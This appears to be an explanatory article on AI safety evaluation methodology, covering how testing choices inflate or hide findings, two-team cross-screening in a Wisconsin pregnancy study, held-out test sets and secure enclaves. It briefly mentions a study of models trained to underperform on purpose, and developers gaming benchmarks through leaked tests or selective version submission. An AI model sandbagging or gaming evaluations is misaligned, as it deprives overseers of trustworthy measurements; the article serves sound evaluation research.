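# Separating the Teams That Plan and Run AI Safety Tests: Does an Information Barrier Make the Findings More Credible?

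## Why it matters who has seen the data before a test is chosen

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does, or could do, harmful things. Evaluators give the model requests or tasks, score its output and report a result, called a safety finding. A finding might be that the model gave dangerous instructions in reply to 13% of harmful requests, or that a new version is no better than the old one at breaking into computer systems. Companies, regulators and customers rely on these findings when they decide whether to release, restrict or buy a model.

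AI safety testing involves four roles. The developer builds and trains the model. The red team, which may include people or other AI systems, searches for ways to make the model fail. The evaluator measures what the model can do or how it behaves, and reports the results. The certifier uses those results to declare that the model meets a safety requirement. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and a developer fills all four if it attacks its own model, measures it and then declares it fit for release. Outside firms, government agencies and independent researchers also evaluate models, and their interests differ. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), therefore asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

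Even an evaluator with no stake in the outcome can reach a false finding by looking at the results before deciding how to test them. This can happen because an evaluator has so much to decide. An information barrier is meant to prevent it. The barrier is a rule or technical measure that keeps one group from seeing specified data, results or plans that another group holds.

### The choices open to an evaluator

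A safety test requires choosing the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets, the grader, the score that counts as a failure, how to handle garbled answers, and which results to report. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty such choices. Most have several defensible options, and some greatly affect the result.

A safety test's result can depend on the instructions given to its grader, typically a second language model that marks each answer harmful or safe. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the answers and the grading model fixed and tried twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%)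 but a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%). GPT-4.1's rate moved by only about two points, and Zhang had no human labels to show which version was the most accurate. The experiment therefore does not prove that any published rate is wrong, but it shows how much a rate can depend on the choice of instructions.

The threshold also matters, because some graders give a score and the evaluator then decides which scores count as misbehaviour. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers repeatedly, changing the grader and the rule for answers that scored exactly at the threshold. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

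The form of the question and the software around the model can also change the result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of six models, Gringras (2026) found that asking the same questions in multiple-choice or open-ended form changed measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. The two forms also used different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole procedure and not a change in the model. One software wrapper, which split each task into pieces for separate calls to the model, made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. An evaluator who tried the wrapper on only one of those models would see either the drop or the gain, but not both.

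A red team's reported success rate depends on how many attempts are counted. Suppose a red team gets past a model's safeguards once in a hundred tries on average, and each try is independent. The success rate is 1% for a single try, but the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is about 63%. Because both figures are correct, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting results at numbers of attempts that the evaluator fixed beforehand.

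Vaccaro also demonstrated what happens when choices multiply, using the example of anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. The demonstration crossed nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for discarding odd answers, for 2,430 combinations. Some combinations showed stronger anchoring than people usually display, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the models. But a researcher who reported only a handful of combinations could have supported any of the three conclusions, and readers would not have known that other combinations gave different results. Running one more combination takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas another round of human subjects takes weeks and costs far more. Little therefore stops a researcher from trying more combinations, and the published paper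 will show hardly any trace of the search.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Measuring the damage requires a few terms from statistics. A null hypothesis is usually the claim that there is no effect, such as that a new model gives harmful answers exactly as often as the old one. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from what the null hypothesis predicts as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. By convention, researchers often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Reading the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true is a mistake, the first one listed in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016).

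Greenland and colleagues point out that "every other assumption" includes the assumption that nobody used interim results to decide which analyses to present. If somebody did, a p-value may be small, or large, only because somebody picked it for its size. A developer who hopes to hear that nothing has changed can be misled if somebody picks out the comparison that shows no change.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that an evaluator compares two versions of a model on 20 kinds of harmful request, and that in truth the versions do not differ on any of them. There are then 20 true null hypotheses. Each test, run at the 0.05 level, has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. So the chance of at least one false finding is

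1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) works through the same calculation for 20 genes. The result is the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false rejection among all the hypotheses tested. The 64% figure assumes that the 20 tests are independent. If they always agreed, the rate would be 5%, and tests of a single model on related requests probably fall somewhere in between. The chance that any particular finding is false is a different quantity, which depends on how many real effects there were to find.

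The standard remedy is to set a stricter significance threshold for each test. For 20 tests, dividing 0.05 by 20 gives a threshold of 0.0025, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. But a stricter threshold reduces power, the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size, and power is already low in safety testing. Gringras calculated that 500 test items per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in safe answers from 90% to about 84%. A smaller evaluation or a stricter threshold would miss such a fall more often, and a reader who took "no significant difference" to mean "no difference" would then be wrong.

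### How an honest analyst goes wrong

Dividing by 20 works only if somebody knows that the number is 20. Suppose the evaluator in the example instead looks through the results, notices that the two versions differ most clearly on requests about computer intrusion, thinks of a sensible reason why they might, and tests only that category. She reports one test and one p-value, and she has not knowingly hidden anything. Yet if the category she notices is always the one with the smallest p-value, she will report a false difference 64% of the time, the same as if she had run all 20 tests and reported only the smallest p-value. If the data had been different, she would have tested a different category and found an equally sensible reason for it.

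*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that the problem of multiple comparisons can arise even when researchers perform only one analysis, because the analyses they would have performed on different data also count as comparisons. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) shows that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data raises the rate of false findings in psychology above the nominal 5%.

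Similar problems arise in AI research. Many researchers now have a language model label texts and then test for differences between groups of texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a search through different labelling models and prompts found at least one significant effect in 94.4% of the cases where no true difference existed. That figure measures how often a deliberate search can succeed and doesn't estimate how often researchers attempt one. Milder selection seems to be common, though. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare passages, and finds that most had published scores above the median of what plausible prompts would give. This could happen without cheating, since a developer may just have published the prompt that worked best during development.

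Picking the prompt with the best score inflates the result. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt is used. The scores will vary around 50 by chance. If this variation is independent across prompts, the best of the 20 will score about 59. On 100 new questions, that prompt's expected score is 50 again.

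It is fine to try 20 prompts, and evaluators often have to, because a clumsy prompt can hide what a model can do. Trying to bring out a model's strongest performance (elicitation) is a normal part of the job. The mistake is to use the same questions for trying out prompts and for the final score. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators, calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union. The guide recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting results on another that nobody has looked at during the tuning.

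That second set is held-out data, which is test material that evaluators keep from the people who build the model, or from those who write the test plan, until the test is run. Developers who get the questions may train the model on them, on purpose or by accident. Planners who see the results may choose the test that suits them, even if evaluators keep the material from developers.

Preregistration is another way to constrain the planner. Researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect any data. This is common in medicine and increasingly so in psychology, but Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Preregistration records what a team decided and when, but not what the team had already seen by then, which an information barrier is meant to limit.

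### Three senses of credibility

The claim that a barrier makes a finding more credible can mean that the finding is more likely to be true, that outsiders have better reason to believe it, or that they actually believe it.

A finding's accuracy and outsiders' reasons to believe it often improve together, but one can improve without the other. An evaluator who avoids looking at the held-out questions makes her finding more likely to be true, but outsiders who cannot check this have no more reason to believe it. If she logs who opened which file and lets outsiders inspect the log, they have better reason to believe her, although the log does not make the finding more accurate. A report that advertises its "independent" testers may persuade the public without improving either the finding's accuracy or the reasons to believe it.

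Much of the case for open methods concerns the second sense. Vaccaro distinguishes reproducibility, whether someone else can run the same code and get the same number, from credibility, whether the number reflects something robust or a setup that somebody adjusted until the number appeared. Published code lets others check reproducibility but not credibility, because it omits the dozens of prompts tried before the final one. The third sense is psychological and needs separate evidence. *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from EGAP, a network of social scientists, holds that transparent research "should be more readily trusted" because its decisions came before its results. This is a sound point about what people have reason to believe, but one would have to measure whether they actually believe it.

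*Exploration, Confirmation, and Replication in the Same Observational Study* (Roy, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a demanding form of barrier in statistics, called two-team cross-screening. Two isolated teams each explore one part of a data set and write the test plan for the part they have not seen. Would this kind of separation help in testing AI models? Suppose the same people work with the same model, test material and budget, once with a barrier that keeps those who write the test plan from seeing the data it will run on, and once without. Is a safety finding made with the barrier more likely to be true, do outsiders have better reason to believe it, and do they in fact believe it more?

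## How two-team cross-screening works and what its first study found

The simplest barrier of this kind needs only one analyst. She splits a data set in two, explores one part freely to decide what to test, and then runs those tests on the part she has not looked at. The statistician David Cox described the idea in 1975. *Split Samples and Design Sensitivity in Observational Studies* (Heller, Rosenbaum and Small, 2009) applied it to observational studies, in which researchers compare people who had some experience with people who did not, without having decided who would have it. Such studies are open to hidden bias, an unrecorded difference between the two groups that could produce the result by itself. Some outcomes and tests withstand hidden bias better than others, and it is hard to tell which without looking at data. With 1,000 matched pairs of people, Heller and colleagues found that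 planning on 100 pairs and testing on the other 900 often made the result materially harder to attribute to hidden bias.

A single split, however, leaves the planning data out of the final test, which reduces the test's power. *Sample Splitting for Valid Powerful Design of Observational Studies* (2024) calls this loss of power the most prominent objection to splitting. Each hypothesis also gets only one test, so the study cannot replicate its own findings.

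In *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses*, Zhao, Small and Rosenbaum (2017) split their data in two and used each half to choose the tests for the other. They paired 234 people who ate a lot of fish with 234 similar people who ate little or none, and compared them on 46 biological measures such as cholesterol and blood lead. In each half, they picked the two measures on which the difference would best withstand hidden bias, and tested only those two in the other half. They therefore had to correct for four tests, instead of the 92 needed to test every measure for both an increase and a decrease. Both halves led them to the same two measures, total mercury and methylmercury in the blood. The smaller correction mattered when they allowed for a very large hidden bias, one that could make the odds of being a heavy fish eater nine times higher for one member of a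 pair than for the other. The corrected p-value for blood mercury was then 0.015 with cross-screening and 0.095 with the usual correction.

In automated cross-screening, one team holds all the data, but before seeing any of it, the team fixes the rule for using one half of the data to make a plan for the other.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the exchange from work on replication by the statisticians Marina Bogomolov and Ruth Heller. In *Assessing replicability of findings across two studies of multiple features* (2015), Bogomolov and Heller start with two separate studies that measure the same long list of features, such as the activity of thousands of genes. They select promising features from each study using that study's data alone, then test only the features selected in both for replication. A real effect in one study may be absent from the other. In one pair of gene-activity studies,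 they estimated that 29% of 22,283 measurements carried a real signal in both studies and 32% in exactly one.

The 2017 paper mentions the two-team version in passing. Zhao and colleagues recommended an explicit algorithm, but noted that their proof would also hold if two coauthors each studied one half of the data informally, "without communicating". Bogomolov, Heller and Small later joined Samrat Roy and two maternal health researchers to try this on real data. *Protocol for an Observational Study on the Effects of Giving Births* (Roy, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) set out the plan under the name "flexible cross-screening". Roy and colleagues released the results in 2025, revised the paper in March 2026 and published it that May in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

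### The four steps

The researchers first meet as one group, before anyone has looked at the outcomes, to agree on how to split the data, which outcomes interest them, and how much total risk of a false rejection they will accept. This discussion is meant to make the two teams' plans overlap. A finding can replicate only if both teams test it, and without the discussion they might choose entirely different outcomes.

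They then divide into two teams, and each team receives one partition. A team can draw graphs, remove faulty records, compare several tests, follow up surprises and think of hypotheses that nobody raised at the meeting. It must then write a test plan for the other partition that states each hypothesis, the expected direction of the effect, the test and the significance threshold.

Once both plans are final, the researchers run each plan on the partition that its authors have not seen.

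The last step is to report two kinds of result. If either plan rejects a hypothesis, it also rejects the global null, the hypothesis of no effect in either partition. The data then support an effect in at least one partition. If both plans test and reject the same hypothesis, the result is a replicable finding, and the data support an effect in each partition.

### Why the guarantee holds

Team A explores partition 1 and writes the plan for partition 2, while Team B does the reverse. The highest acceptable family-wise error rate for the whole study, α, is usually 0.05. Each team gets half of it, so its plan must have at most an α/2 chance of any false rejection on fresh data.

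Suppose that partition 1 has come out in some particular way. Team A has seen nothing else, so its plan is now as settled as if somebody had written it years earlier. Partition 2 is independent of partition 1, which means that knowing partition 1 gives no information about the chance variation in partition 2. For Team A's plan, partition 2 is fresh data, and the chance of a false rejection there is at most α/2. Since this is true however partition 1 came out, it is also true on average:

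P(false rejection in partition 2) ≤ α/2.

The same argument with the partitions exchanged covers Team B's plan:

P(false rejection in partition 1) ≤ α/2.

The chance that at least one of two things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the Bonferroni inequality. So

P(false rejection in either partition) ≤ α/2 + α/2 = α.

This sum is a valid limit whether or not the two teams' errors are related. Zhao and colleagues explain that it would be a mistake to replace it with the slightly smaller figure for two independent errors, because the errors may be related even though the partitions are independent. Whether Team A's plan goes wrong depends on both partition 1, which shaped the plan, and partition 2, which supplied the test data. Whether Team B's plan goes wrong also depends on both partitions.

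The proof does not restrict what Team A does with partition 1. The team can examine 20 outcomes or 2,000 without keeping count, because its plan will run on different data. The honest evaluator who noticed a striking category and then tested it would do no harm here, as long as she tested it in the other partition.

The plan must stay within α/2. With five hypotheses and a limit of 0.025, a team could test each at 0.005. It could also put the hypotheses in a fixed order, test each at the full 0.025, and stop at the first one it fails to reject. The second method also stays within the limit, because the plan can make a false rejection only if it rejects the earliest true null hypothesis in the order, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%. Its drawback is that one failure to reject near the top leaves all the later hypotheses untested.

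The guarantee also covers replicable findings, meaning claims that an effect exists in both partitions. Such a claim is false if the effect is missing from either partition. Researchers must reject the null hypothesis in both partitions to make the claim, so every false claim of replication includes at least one rejection of a true null hypothesis. The sum above already counts these errors, so the chance of making any false claim of replication is also at most α. Bogomolov and Heller prove this for two studies, assuming only that the p-value for each true null hypothesis in one study is independent of the other study's p-values. This is a weaker condition than requiring every result in one study to be independent of every result in the other.

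Agreement between partitions can be weaker evidence than multiplying their error rates would imply. If each partition is tested at 2.5%, the chance of falsely claiming an effect in both can be as high as 2.5%. This happens when the effect is large in partition 1 and absent from partition 2, because the test in partition 1 will reject almost every time and the false claim then depends on partition 2 alone. The chance is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%, only for a single hypothesis, fixed in advance, with no effect in either partition.

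The method relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the partitions are independent. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the data come in related clusters, such as pupils from the same schools, each cluster must go whole into one partition, and that a single series of measurements over time cannot be split this way. The second is that each test is valid in the partition where it runs. A hidden bias can push a test towards a false rejection no matter who chose it, so keeping the teams apart does not solve this problem.

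### Why one team cannot explore both partitions

If one team did all the work, it would explore partition 1 and write a plan for partition 2, and the proof would hold up to that point. The team would then open partition 2 to write a plan for partition 1. But it would remember which outcomes looked best in partition 1, and it would probably find some reason in partition 2 to choose one of them. The final test in partition 1 would then repeat a result the team had already seen.

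In the proof, the step that fails is the claim that, once partition 2 is known, the plan for partition 1 is settled. It still depends on partition 1 through the team's memory. The damage can be large. Take 20 outcomes with no real effects and independent tests, and suppose that the team always ends up choosing the outcome that did best in partition 1. Its chance of a false rejection there is

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 0.40,

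when it should be at most 0.025. This is a worst case made up for illustration, and a careful team might do much better. But nobody could say how much better, so the guarantee would be gone.

A fixed rule also solves the problem, without a second team. In an example from Roy and colleagues, the analyst tests every outcome on a list in one partition, then takes the M outcomes with p-values below 0.025 and tests each in the other partition at level 0.025/M. One team, or one computer, can apply this rule in both directions, because the rule and the data in partition 2 determine the plan for partition 1, so nobody's memory of the data can affect it.

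A preset rule can therefore keep false rejections down without isolating anyone, but isolation also lets people use judgement. In their protocol, Roy and colleagues hoped that a team that had seen how the differences were distributed could choose a more suitable test, combine several survey years, or put forward an outcome that narrowly missed the cut-off if many outcomes seemed to show effects. The team could also come up with new hypotheses, although the protocol limited claims of replication to 18 outcomes fixed in advance. Other designs can give a lone analyst some of the same freedom. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) describes a method that lets her search freely for a subgroup that benefits from a treatment, provided that each choice depends only on data outside the group she has yet to test.

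Using judgement to choose the tests makes the work harder to check. Zhao and colleagues preferred an algorithm partly because it is the most public way to choose them. Anyone with the data can rerun the algorithm and see whether it produces the same plan. With two teams, the findings have the same mathematical protection as those from a fixed rule if the teams did not talk. Outsiders can read the plans and rerun the tests, but they have to trust that the teams kept apart.

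### The Wisconsin study

Roy and colleagues used the method to study how carrying an unwanted pregnancy to term affects a woman later in life. Their data came from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which followed a random third of Wisconsin's 1957 high school graduates, surveying them about once a decade. At about 36, the women answered questions about each of their pregnancies. A pregnancy counted as unwanted if the woman had wanted neither to become pregnant then nor to have another baby later. Most of the pregnancies came before 1973, while abortion was illegal in Wisconsin. Later surveys, at about 53, 65 and 72, recorded the women's health, mood and finances.

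No one could run this as an experiment, so the researchers matched each woman who had an unwanted pregnancy with a woman who had not had one by that date but was similar in childhood circumstances, education, number of children and other characteristics. They matched on education only up to the date of the pregnancy, because an unwanted pregnancy at 18 might itself keep a woman out of college. This produced 325 pairs of Catholic women and 383 pairs of non-Catholic women.

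A random split would have been enough for the proof, but the researchers split by religion because they also wanted replication to provide some protection against hidden bias. Suppose a study in New York finds that people who eat fish live longer. Fish is fairly expensive there, and people who buy it may take care of their health in other ways. Repeating the study in Philadelphia would probably repeat the bias. A study of fishermen's wives in Norway would be more informative, since they may eat fish just because their husbands could not sell it. That study could also be biased, but a sceptic would need two different biases to explain the two similar results.

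Religion was supposed to serve the same purpose in Wisconsin. Some Catholic women may have had unwanted pregnancies because they followed their Church's teaching against contraception, while non-Catholic women were more likely to have had them because they or their partners chose not to use contraception or used it badly. If both groups later had more depression, a link between personality and careless contraception could not explain the Catholic result. This reasoning is plausible but untested, and the researchers say the survey has no data on whether the Church's teaching affected what Catholic women did. A reviewer asked whether "unwanted pregnancy" meant the same thing in both groups. The researchers replied that abortion was illegal for all the women, so women in both groups carried unintended pregnancies to term.

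Each team had two statisticians and one maternal health researcher. In the joint discussion, they had settled on five areas: depression, psychological well-being, physical health, alcohol use and economic well-being.

#### Team A and the income puzzle

Team A explored the Catholic data. Women who had had an unwanted pregnancy scored higher on a standard depression questionnaire at 53 (p = 0.017) and lower on self-acceptance. The team found no clear differences in physical health, smoking or drinking. It also found, unexpectedly, that these women had higher incomes than the women they were matched with.

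To explain the difference, Team A checked five things that might connect an unwanted pregnancy with income. It found that the women had held more separate jobs, divorced or separated more often, and had more children from further unwanted pregnancies. These all seemed more likely to lower income than raise it. The team then compared sources of income and found that the gap came from pensions, annuities and survivors' benefits, while wages and business earnings did not differ significantly between the groups. It could not explain this as an effect of unwanted pregnancy, so it left income out of its plan.

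Dropping a significant result because it was puzzling, which would look suspicious in an ordinary study, could not raise the error rate here because Team A had not seen the non-Catholic data on which its plan would run. Dropping it could still have made the study miss a real effect, since the guarantee limits only false rejections. The search also led to three new hypotheses, about jobs, divorces and further children, which were not among the outcomes agreed at the start.

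Team A's final plan for the non-Catholic data had three stages. The first tested the depression score at the 0.025 level. If that test succeeded, the second stage divided the 0.025 among three hypotheses, with 0.0125 for self-acceptance and 0.00625 each for divorces and further children. The third stage tested the number of jobs, but only if all three second-stage tests succeeded.

#### Team B and the order of its tests

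Team B explored the non-Catholic data and allowed for hidden bias from the start. It tested each outcome twice, first assuming no hidden bias and then assuming a bias that could raise a woman's odds of an unwanted pregnancy by 20% compared with her match. One part of the depression questionnaire stood out because women who had had an unwanted pregnancy were less likely to report positive feelings, such as being happy or enjoying life. The p-value was 0.0003 assuming no hidden bias and 0.0082 allowing for it. The result was similar when the team restricted the analysis to more closely matched pairs and filled in missing answers from a later survey.

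Team B put this measure first in a fixed sequence of six tests for the Catholic data, each at the 0.025 significance level. The second test repeated the first with an allowance for hidden bias. The third checked whether the effect depended on the woman's age at the pregnancy, and the fourth used the overall depression score.

#### Four rejections and no replication

Team A's plan rejected the null hypothesis for depression, self-acceptance, divorces and further children on the non-Catholic data, but not for the number of jobs. The first test in Team B's plan did not reject its null hypothesis on the Catholic data, and testing stopped there. The study therefore rejected four global nulls, all under Team A's plan, and had no replicable findings.

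The absence of replication is weaker evidence about Catholic women than it might appear, because Team B's plan ended before testing the only outcome that could have replicated. That outcome was the overall depression score, the only one that both teams planned to test for an effect of unwanted pregnancy. The estimated effects on the score were similar, at 3.2 points for Catholics (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6) and 2.9 for non-Catholics (0.1 to 5.5). Team A's exploratory p-value for the Catholic women was 0.017, also below 0.025. If Team B had put the overall score first and used the same test as Team A, depression would have been a replicable finding.

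Nobody can reorder the plan now, because anyone who did so would already know the results. This restriction is an intended part of the design, and Team B had a sensible reason for its order, because its chosen measure had given by far the strongest result in the data it could see. But a reader told only that "nothing replicated" could wrongly conclude that the two groups of women differed.

The split by religion also gave no protection against hidden bias, because that protection required agreement between the groups, and all four rejections come from non-Catholic women alone. Team A's plan, unlike Team B's, included no tests that allowed for hidden bias. Such bias could arise if, for instance, a marriage was already in trouble, which might make a pregnancy unwanted and a divorce more likely. The researchers matched women on whether they were married, but not on how the marriage was going.

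### How much did exploration add?

During the joint discussion, before anyone explored the outcomes, the researchers had also chosen two established methods for comparison. Automated cross-screening had the most power to detect replication among the alternatives in their simulations, and Holm's method, applied to all the data, had the most power against global nulls. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α divided by the number of tests, the next with α divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

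| Method | Outcomes with a rejected null hypothesis | Replicable findings |
|---|---|---|
| Two-team cross-screening | Depression score, self-acceptance, divorces, further children from unwanted pregnancies | None |
| Automated cross-screening | Depression score | None |
| Holm's method on all the data | Depression score, low positive feelings | Not tested |

Roy and colleagues credit exploration with three discoveries that the preset methods missed: self-acceptance, divorces and further children. The last two were not on the original list, so no preset method working from that list could have found them. Team A thought of them only because it was trying to explain the income result.

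Self-acceptance, by contrast, was on the list from the beginning. The automated method selected three outcomes from the Catholic data (depression, self-acceptance and income) and tested them on the non-Catholic data, where it rejected the null hypothesis only for depression. A stricter threshold does not explain why it missed self-acceptance. After rejecting the hypothesis for depression, Holm's method would have compared the next smallest p-value with 0.0125, the same level that Team A gave to self-acceptance. The choice of test probably explains the difference. The protocol specified a standard rank test for the automated method, whereas Team A compared four tests on the Catholic data and chose the one with the smallest p-value. A preset rule can also choose a test this way. The rule in the fish study tried two tests on one half of the data and used the better one on the other half. The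 self-acceptance result is therefore evidence for letting data guide the choice of test, but it does not show that a second team was necessary.

The income result partly supports Team A's decision to leave income out. The automated method used part of its error allowance to test income in the non-Catholic data and detected no effect, so by that measure Team A lost nothing by omitting it.

Exploration also had a drawback. Holm's method rejected the null hypothesis for low positive feelings, but the two-team design missed it because Team A didn't test it and Team B's test failed to reject it. The two-team design still rejected four null hypotheses to Holm's two, which is encouraging, but this result comes from one data set in which nobody knows which effects are real. The comparison shows that two teams found more, and the proof limits how often such findings are false through chance. Neither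 shows that these particular findings are more likely to be true than the ones from Holm's method.

### What the researchers would change

Roy and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch between the plans to Team A knowing the Wisconsin data better than Team B and considering more outcomes beyond the agreed list. A longer joint discussion might have led to more similar plans. The proof still holds if that discussion takes place before anyone has seen the outcomes, but the teams would think less independently. That would weaken another benefit the researchers claim for the design, which is that a result both teams reach is less likely to be a product of one team's way of analysing data.

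They also question how the teams chose their tests. Each team picked the test with the smallest p-value in the partition it could see. Some of that test's advantage is luck, which won't carry over to the other partition. Tests that adapt to the data might have been safer.

Splitting the data by a meaningful feature creates a deeper problem. If an effect differs between the partitions, what a team learns from one may be useless for the other. Zhao and colleagues had already warned that when a treatment works in only one group, each group gives "highly misleading advice" about the other. Splitting this way can therefore make the plans worse, even though it makes agreement between the partitions more persuasive. With a random split of one population, each half is a good guide to the other, but agreement between them adds little because any bias in the data will be in both.

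For researchers who worry that effects will differ, Roy and colleagues suggest splitting the data at random into parts of 20%, 20% and 60%. Team A explores the first 20% and writes a plan for the other 80%. Team B explores the second 20% and writes a plan for the rest. Both teams see Catholic and non-Catholic women and can plan tests for each group, so they can still check whether results replicate across religion. The 60% appears in both final analyses, but the proof still works because each plan runs only on data its team has not seen, and adding the two error rates does not require the final tests to be independent. Each team has less data for planning and more for testing.

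The design can also handle two features at once. Religion and college education, for example, would divide the women into four groups. Two teams could each explore two of the groups and write separate plans for the other two, with an error limit of 0.05/4 for each plan. Or four teams could each explore three groups and write a plan for the fourth. In both versions, the four limits add up to 0.05. But with four teams, three of them know each group's data, and the team writing the plan for that group must learn nothing from them. In simulations, the researchers found no clear gain in power from using three teams, and they leave open how best to organise more than two.

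## Who is kept from seeing what in current AI evaluations

In the Wisconsin study, neither team could see the data its own plan would run on. AI evaluators also hide information from one another and call the resulting tests "blind", "held-out" or "independent". These words cover four different barriers, each dealing with a different problem.

| Hidden material | People who may not see it | Problem the barrier prevents |
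|---|---|---|
| Test items | The developer | An inflated score, because the model trained on the test or the developer tuned the model to it |
| Model weights | The evaluator | Theft or leakage of the model |
| Certifying data (the data on which the final test runs) | The people who write the test plan | A false finding, because somebody chose the test after seeing the results |
| The true answer | The investigator | Undeserved confidence in a method, because the investigator already knew what to find |

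Developers train models on much of the internet, so a published test question can accidentally end up in the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of the 31 models they examined. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that leaked material inflates scores more when there is more of it and when the model is larger. A model that has learned to refuse the particular requests in a safety test will look safer than it is.

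Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Hiding them from the evaluator can make a test possible, because a developer who fears theft may otherwise refuse it. However, it also limits what the evaluator can examine, and it does not correct any error in the findings.

Two-team cross-screening includes only the barrier around the certifying data, and hiding test items from the developer does not replace that barrier. The evaluator who noticed a striking difference on computer intrusion, and then tested only that category, would have made the same mistake with prompts that no developer had ever seen. Secret questions also don't stop developers from selecting results, because developers need only the scores to do so. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one company tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena,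 a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and then published the top scorer.

Researchers hide the true answer when they want to test an investigator's methods, as the UK AI Security Institute did when one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another had to work out which. Double-blind trials in medicine are similar. Neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug, so their expectations cannot bias the result. In AI, however, "double-blind evaluation" has come to mean that the developer cannot see the test items and the evaluator cannot see the weights, though both may know which model is being tested and what they hope to find.

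### Why both sides want privacy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the conflict using sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let P_E and R_M be the corresponding sets with the roles exchanged. A mutual privacy problem exists when

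P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

so that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

Besides the weights, owners have reason to hide a model's design and training methods, which a competitor could copy, and the workings of its safeguards, which an attacker could then get round more easily. Evaluators sometimes need this same information. To measure the most harm a model could do, they want a version without safeguards. They may also need the training data to distinguish reasoning from recall. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive once you know that the model may have trained on many similar drawings of animals.

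Evaluators want to hide their test sets, and sometimes their methods and scoring rules, because a developer who knows the rules can build a model to satisfy them. Test questions about weapons or computer intrusion may also be dangerous if they leak.

Some of these secrets deserve less protection than others. A model's owner might want to hide which version an evaluator tested so that it could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about the model but would let people check that two versions were the same. Their definition of information includes assurances of this kind, which matters in practice because a party does not always need to see something to be sure of it.

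Bucknall and colleagues conclude that mutual privacy is essential to effective outside evaluation of proprietary models. Their case is strongest when an evaluator wants to reuse a test set on a model that runs only on the developer's servers. It is weaker when an evaluator writes new questions for a single test and then retires them, since the developer cannot have trained on questions that did not yet exist. Evaluators can largely avoid the problem with models whose weights are downloadable, because they can run those models on their own machines. Developers of the leading proprietary models rarely allow that. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received such a model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

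### Prompts held in reserve

Benchmark makers commonly publish some of their questions and keep the rest private. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this with AILuminate, which tests how models respond to hazardous requests. Its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private prompts for the official test. Developers also had no access to the model that grades the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). With access, a developer could train a model to give answers that the grader scores highly. The US standards agency NIST has announced a similar service, in which developers can volunteer models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment, beginning with image analysis.

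Evaluators usually test a proprietary model through its API, the interface through which outside software sends it requests, so the developer's servers receive even private prompts as plain text. Evaluators have relied on contracts and promises not to keep logs. Trask and colleagues accept that these measures have long kept prompts confidential, but argue that they cannot rule out an accidental leak into later training.

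MLCommons has a further reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed. Sending them through an ordinary API would risk exposing them. Using them safely on a proprietary model requires a way to run the model on them without showing the prompts to the developer or the weights to MLCommons.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a computing environment that hides its contents from whoever owns the computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An owner who took out the memory and inspected it would find only scrambled data.

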